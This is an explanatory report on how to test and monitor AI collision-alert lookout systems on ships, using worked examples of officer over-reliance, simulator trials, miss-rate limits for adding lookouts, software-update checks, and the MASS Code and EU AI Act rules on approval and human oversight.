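Manufacturers often report how well their software finds objects in labelled images. *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* shows that the usual measures fail at sea and proposes two designed for ships. Even with better measures, an image test leaves out the officer who uses the system. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* points out that measures of technical success do not capture users' understanding, their workload or whether they trust the system appropriately.

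Suppose system A misses 3% of dangerous contacts and system B misses 5%. Officers miss 40% of the contacts that system A misses, because its display reassures them, but only 20% of those that system B misses. If officers also miss 0.1% of the contacts that get an alert, they would fail to notice about 13 in every 1,000 dangerous contacts with system A and 11 with system B. A buyer who compared only the software's miss rates would choose system A, even though officers miss more dangerous contacts when using it.

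Comparing human and machine performance also can't show how a navigator would behave after months of receiving the software's alerts, though it is a sensible way to study replacement. The eye-tracking trials described earlier, led by the Technical University of Denmark, made that comparison because maritime authorities were considering whether ships could leave the bridge temporarily unattended, as Blanke, Hansen and colleagues explain in *Outlook for Navigation* (2019).

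Kalevi Tervo of ABB told Marine Link that "equivalent or better" performance on a single function doesn't mean much because humans and automation are so different. The software may find distant ships sooner than a person but miss kayaks that a person would see. This is a good reason to compare whole watches with and without the system.

### A trial of officer and system together

In the following trial, 96 of the owner's officers each keep one two-hour watch in a simulator. Half of them, chosen at random, have the AI alert system. All of them get the same traffic, radio calls and paperwork.

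1. The organisers collect real recordings in which the software missed a boat, and rebuild those scenes in the simulator. Boats that they invent may be too easy to see.
2. For the first hour, the system works correctly, so that officers have a chance to get used to it.
3. In the second hour, one of the rebuilt boats approaches and the system gives no alert. Officers without the system meet the same boats in the same conditions.
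4. The organisers record when the officer notices the boat, when the ship starts to turn and how far away the boat passes. A turn that comes too late counts as a miss.
5. Someone who doesn't know which group the officer was in scores the result.

Planting only one miss per watch is important because an officer who meets several in two hours will quickly learn to keep searching. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017) describes an aid that uses a person's eye movements to guide their search, and its developers assumed that half of all images contain a target. Boats that the system misses are much rarer at sea.

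The traffic should also include several encounters in a row. Mariners in the survey of operator attitudes doubted that an AI assistant could handle these as well as it handles isolated ones.

Suppose the trial gives these results, split by visibility and type of target:

| Planted boat | Missed with the system | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Large ship, clear | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Small boat, clear | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
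| Large ship, fog | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Small boat, fog | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All | 8 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

In the earlier example, the system stopped helping if officers missed more than about 38% of the contacts it missed. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 38%, the owner can accept at most 12 misses out of 48. Eight misses pass this test because the upper confidence limit is then about 28%.

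There may be a problem with small boats in fog that the average doesn't show. Six of the 12 officers with the system missed them, compared with three of the 12 without it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. The owner should run more sessions with small boats in fog, and call an extra lookout in those conditions in the meantime.

The 38% break-even point is also based on the assumption that unaided officers miss 2% of all dangerous contacts. The group without the system can test this if each watch includes ten ordinary dangerous contacts, or 480 in total. If the officers miss ten of them, the true rate could be from about 1% to 3.8%. At 1%, the break-even point falls to 18% and the owner could accept no more than three misses out of 48, so the results in the table would fail.

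Ten dangerous contacts are more than a ship normally meets in two months, so all the officers will probably be more alert than usual. A separate set of watches with fewer dangerous contacts would give a more realistic figure but cost more.

### The evidence for commercial systems

The Maritime Executive says real-world test data suggest that tools like Orca AI's lookout system reduce collision risk. The evidence it describes comes from Seaspan, which expanded from limited trials to 100 ships.

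Managers there reported an immediate improvement in safety after using the system's data to coach captains on arrivals and departures. The article doesn't compare these ships with ships that lacked the system, and it quotes only Torsten Pedersen, who ran the expansion, and Orca AI's chief executive.

The improvement may be real, but it's hard to attribute to the alerts. Captains may have manoeuvred more carefully because they knew managers were reviewing their data. Some of the risky patterns came from local pilots' decisions, and Seaspan used the data to discuss those decisions with the pilots. Arrivals and departures are also busy periods when the crew expects danger, so they provide little information about a fishing boat missed at three in the morning.

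The published figures of a 97% detection rate for Zoe and 250 collision scenarios for Anschütz, both mentioned earlier, describe the equipment but don't measure what a crew does when it fails. Every participant in the user test by Christensen and colleagues found hazard detection more useful than no guidance, but the researchers used no rating scales and did not score performance.

A fleet owner could get much better evidence by installing the system in stages. An owner with 100 ships could randomly choose 50 to get it first and compare them with the other 50 until those get it too. The comparison should use passing distances from radar and AIS, because the system's own records leave out the boats it missed.

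Close passes are more common than collisions, so counting them can show sooner whether the system makes a difference. Suppose 10% of dangerous contacts pass too close without the system and 7% with it. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,350 dangerous contacts in each group, or nearly seven months with 50 ships per group. It would take longer if a few ships accounted for most of the close passes.

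### Approval and testing under the MASS Code

Chapter 6 of the MASS Code has five approval steps, which may overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and the applicant agrees on the detailed criteria with the flag state's Administration. The owner of an AI lookout that only advises can follow the same steps voluntarily.

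Under paragraph 9.12, testing should include detailed simulation and tests of components, their integration and the whole system. IMO also expects remote operators to take an active part in validation "in real-case scenarios" before certification. Owners should include officers on board too, although the paragraph doesn't mention them, which is a strange omission for a code that covers crewed ships.

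Chapters 5, 6 and 9 set no maximum miss rate and no minimum number of contacts, so the applicant and the Administration have to choose both. They also need an estimate of how often a conventional watch misses something to apply the benchmark properly.

An applicant needs time at sea to collect evidence, but the ship can't operate without a certificate, so Chapter 5 provides for provisional certificates. The Administration can issue one before the full-scale test if it has accepted any simulation results and the individual systems have passed their tests. It also sets the period and area for the trial. IMO expects extra protection during testing, such as a different mode of operation. For a lookout system, this could mean keeping the full human watch.

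One ship would meet about 24 dangerous contacts during a six-month provisional certificate. Even if the system missed none of them, that would only show that it misses less than about 12% of such contacts. The Administration should therefore treat final approval as the start of data collection in service.

### Finding misses after installation

IMO expects logs to support the analysis of performance, failures and incidents. Paragraph 9.10 sets a 30-day minimum for keeping them. The SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply to every MASS.

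Thirty days is too short to find misses, because a system that misses 5% of the example ship's dangerous contacts misses only one every five months. An owner should permanently save the radar, AIS and camera data for every dangerous contact, starting 20 minutes before the closest approach.

The most productive way to search for missed alerts is to replay the radar and AIS tracks. A program can list every vessel that was on course to pass within half a mile and check whether the system gave an alert in time. It should use the tracks from before either ship turned. Otherwise, it will leave out the boats that the officer avoided early, which may include those that only the officer saw.

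Random samples of video will rarely show a missed boat. If the system misses one boat every five months and each is visible for 12 minutes, a randomly chosen minute has about one chance in 18,000 of showing a missed boat. Reviewers should watch periods when the radar tracked something that the camera software didn't, or when the officer changed course without an alert.

The crew can supply the rest through near-miss reports and the contacts they enter by hand when they override the system. Both depend on officers noticing the boat and being willing to report it. A rise in reports may mean that the system has become worse or that officers are more willing to report, so the owner should compare the reports with the radar replay.

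The overlap between the two sources can also help estimate how many misses neither of them found. A fleet of 100 ships meets about 400 dangerous contacts a month, so a 5% miss rate means 20 misses. Suppose the replay finds 12 misses, the crews report 10, and 6 appear in both lists. The crews therefore found half of the replay's misses. If they found half of all misses, the total is

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

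The two lists contain 16 different misses, so about four more are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the sources are independent, but radar and people both tend to miss small wooden boats, so the true total is probably higher. Staged targets are the best check on boats that neither source is likely to find.

### When to add a lookout or withdraw the system

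An owner should set limits on misses before installation, because it's tempting to explain them away after paying for the system. The limits below use the example trial, in which officers missed at most about 28% of the contacts that the system missed. At that rate, the system stops helping when it misses more than about 6.8% of dangerous contacts, compared with an expected 5%.

| Estimated misses | Action |
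|---|---|
| One that leads to a collision or an emergency turn | Add a lookout in similar conditions on every ship with the same software |
| Two on one ship in a month | Add a lookout on that ship and inspect its sensors |
| 28 or more in a month across 100 ships | Add a lookout across the fleet and look for a common cause |
| 82 or more in three months across 100 ships | Withdraw the system, unless every ship can keep the extra lookout |

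If the miss rate is still 5%, each ship has about a 1.4% chance of two misses in a month, so one or two ships in the fleet will reach this limit by chance each month. That is acceptable for a limit that triggers a precaution, but it would be a poor reason to withdraw the system. The fleet would reach 28 misses by chance in about one month in 20. The last limit is the 6.8% rate applied to 1,200 contacts.

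Withdrawing the system can make a ship less safe at first if its officers have lost skill, so the extra lookout should stay until they have practised without the alerts. If all the misses happen in fog, the owner can exclude fog from the design domain and keep using the system in clear weather.

Keeping the system may also be better if the ship can supply an extra lookout. If the officer and lookout together miss only 10% of the contacts that the system misses, the system helps as long as its miss rate is below about 19%. This assumes that false alarms haven't led the crew to ignore real alerts.

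### After a software update

A new version of the software may find more boats overall but miss a type that the old version found. Officers won't expect this, and the miss rate measured for the old version no longer applies.

Paragraph 5.2.2 of the MASS Code calls for an additional survey after major modifications to autonomous or remotely operated systems. IMO's examples include updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. A retrained classifier may detect fewer kayaks without affecting any of these. The examples aren't exhaustive, so the owner should ask the Administration whether such an update needs a survey. After any software change, IMO also expects owners to re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship works.

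An owner can avoid starting the evidence again from zero by testing both versions on the same recordings:

1. The manufacturer lists what has changed, including training images and alert thresholds.
2. The owner runs both versions on all saved dangerous contacts, including every known miss. Some of these recordings should be ones that the manufacturer has never received, because software usually does well on pictures used to train it.
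3. An expert examines every contact that the old version found and the new one missed.
4. A few ships run the new version silently for a month while officers continue to use the old one.
5. The owner tells officers which boats the new version finds less reliably, then releases it to a few ships before the rest.
6. The owner keeps the old version ready to restore.

Suppose the new version finds 20 of the 50 contacts that the old one missed but misses 5 that the old one found. Total misses fall from 50 to 35. But if all five new misses are unlit boats, the update may increase expected harm, and the owner should ask the manufacturer to fix this first. The officer trial needs repeating only if the update changes the display, the alerts or the kinds of boat that the system misses.

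### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight on ships?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. This includes helping people to understand a system's limits, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The article does not apply directly to marine equipment.

The Act divides existing product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. It imposes its own requirements on high-risk AI in Section A products, but leaves Section B products, including those covered by the Marine Equipment Directive, mainly to the laws for each industry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, generally applies only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 to high-risk AI in Section B products, which leaves out Article 14.

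The EU's AI Act may still affect ships indirectly. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 105* requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. EU lawmakers expect the industry laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but set no date for ships. The Act's deadline of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products therefore doesn't make Article 14, the human oversight requirement, binding on an AI lookout.

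Some AI lookouts may fall outside the Directive, because it covers equipment that needs flag-state approval under international conventions, and no convention requires an AI lookout. Article 14 would then apply to them only if they were high-risk for another reason.

The 2026 amendments also created a voluntary way to test ship equipment against Article 14. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products, to assess whether it meets requirements that include human oversight. The manufacturer must agree a testing plan with the national authority. A manufacturer could use such a test to measure how officers and the system perform together at sea, if its flag state has adopted the necessary framework.
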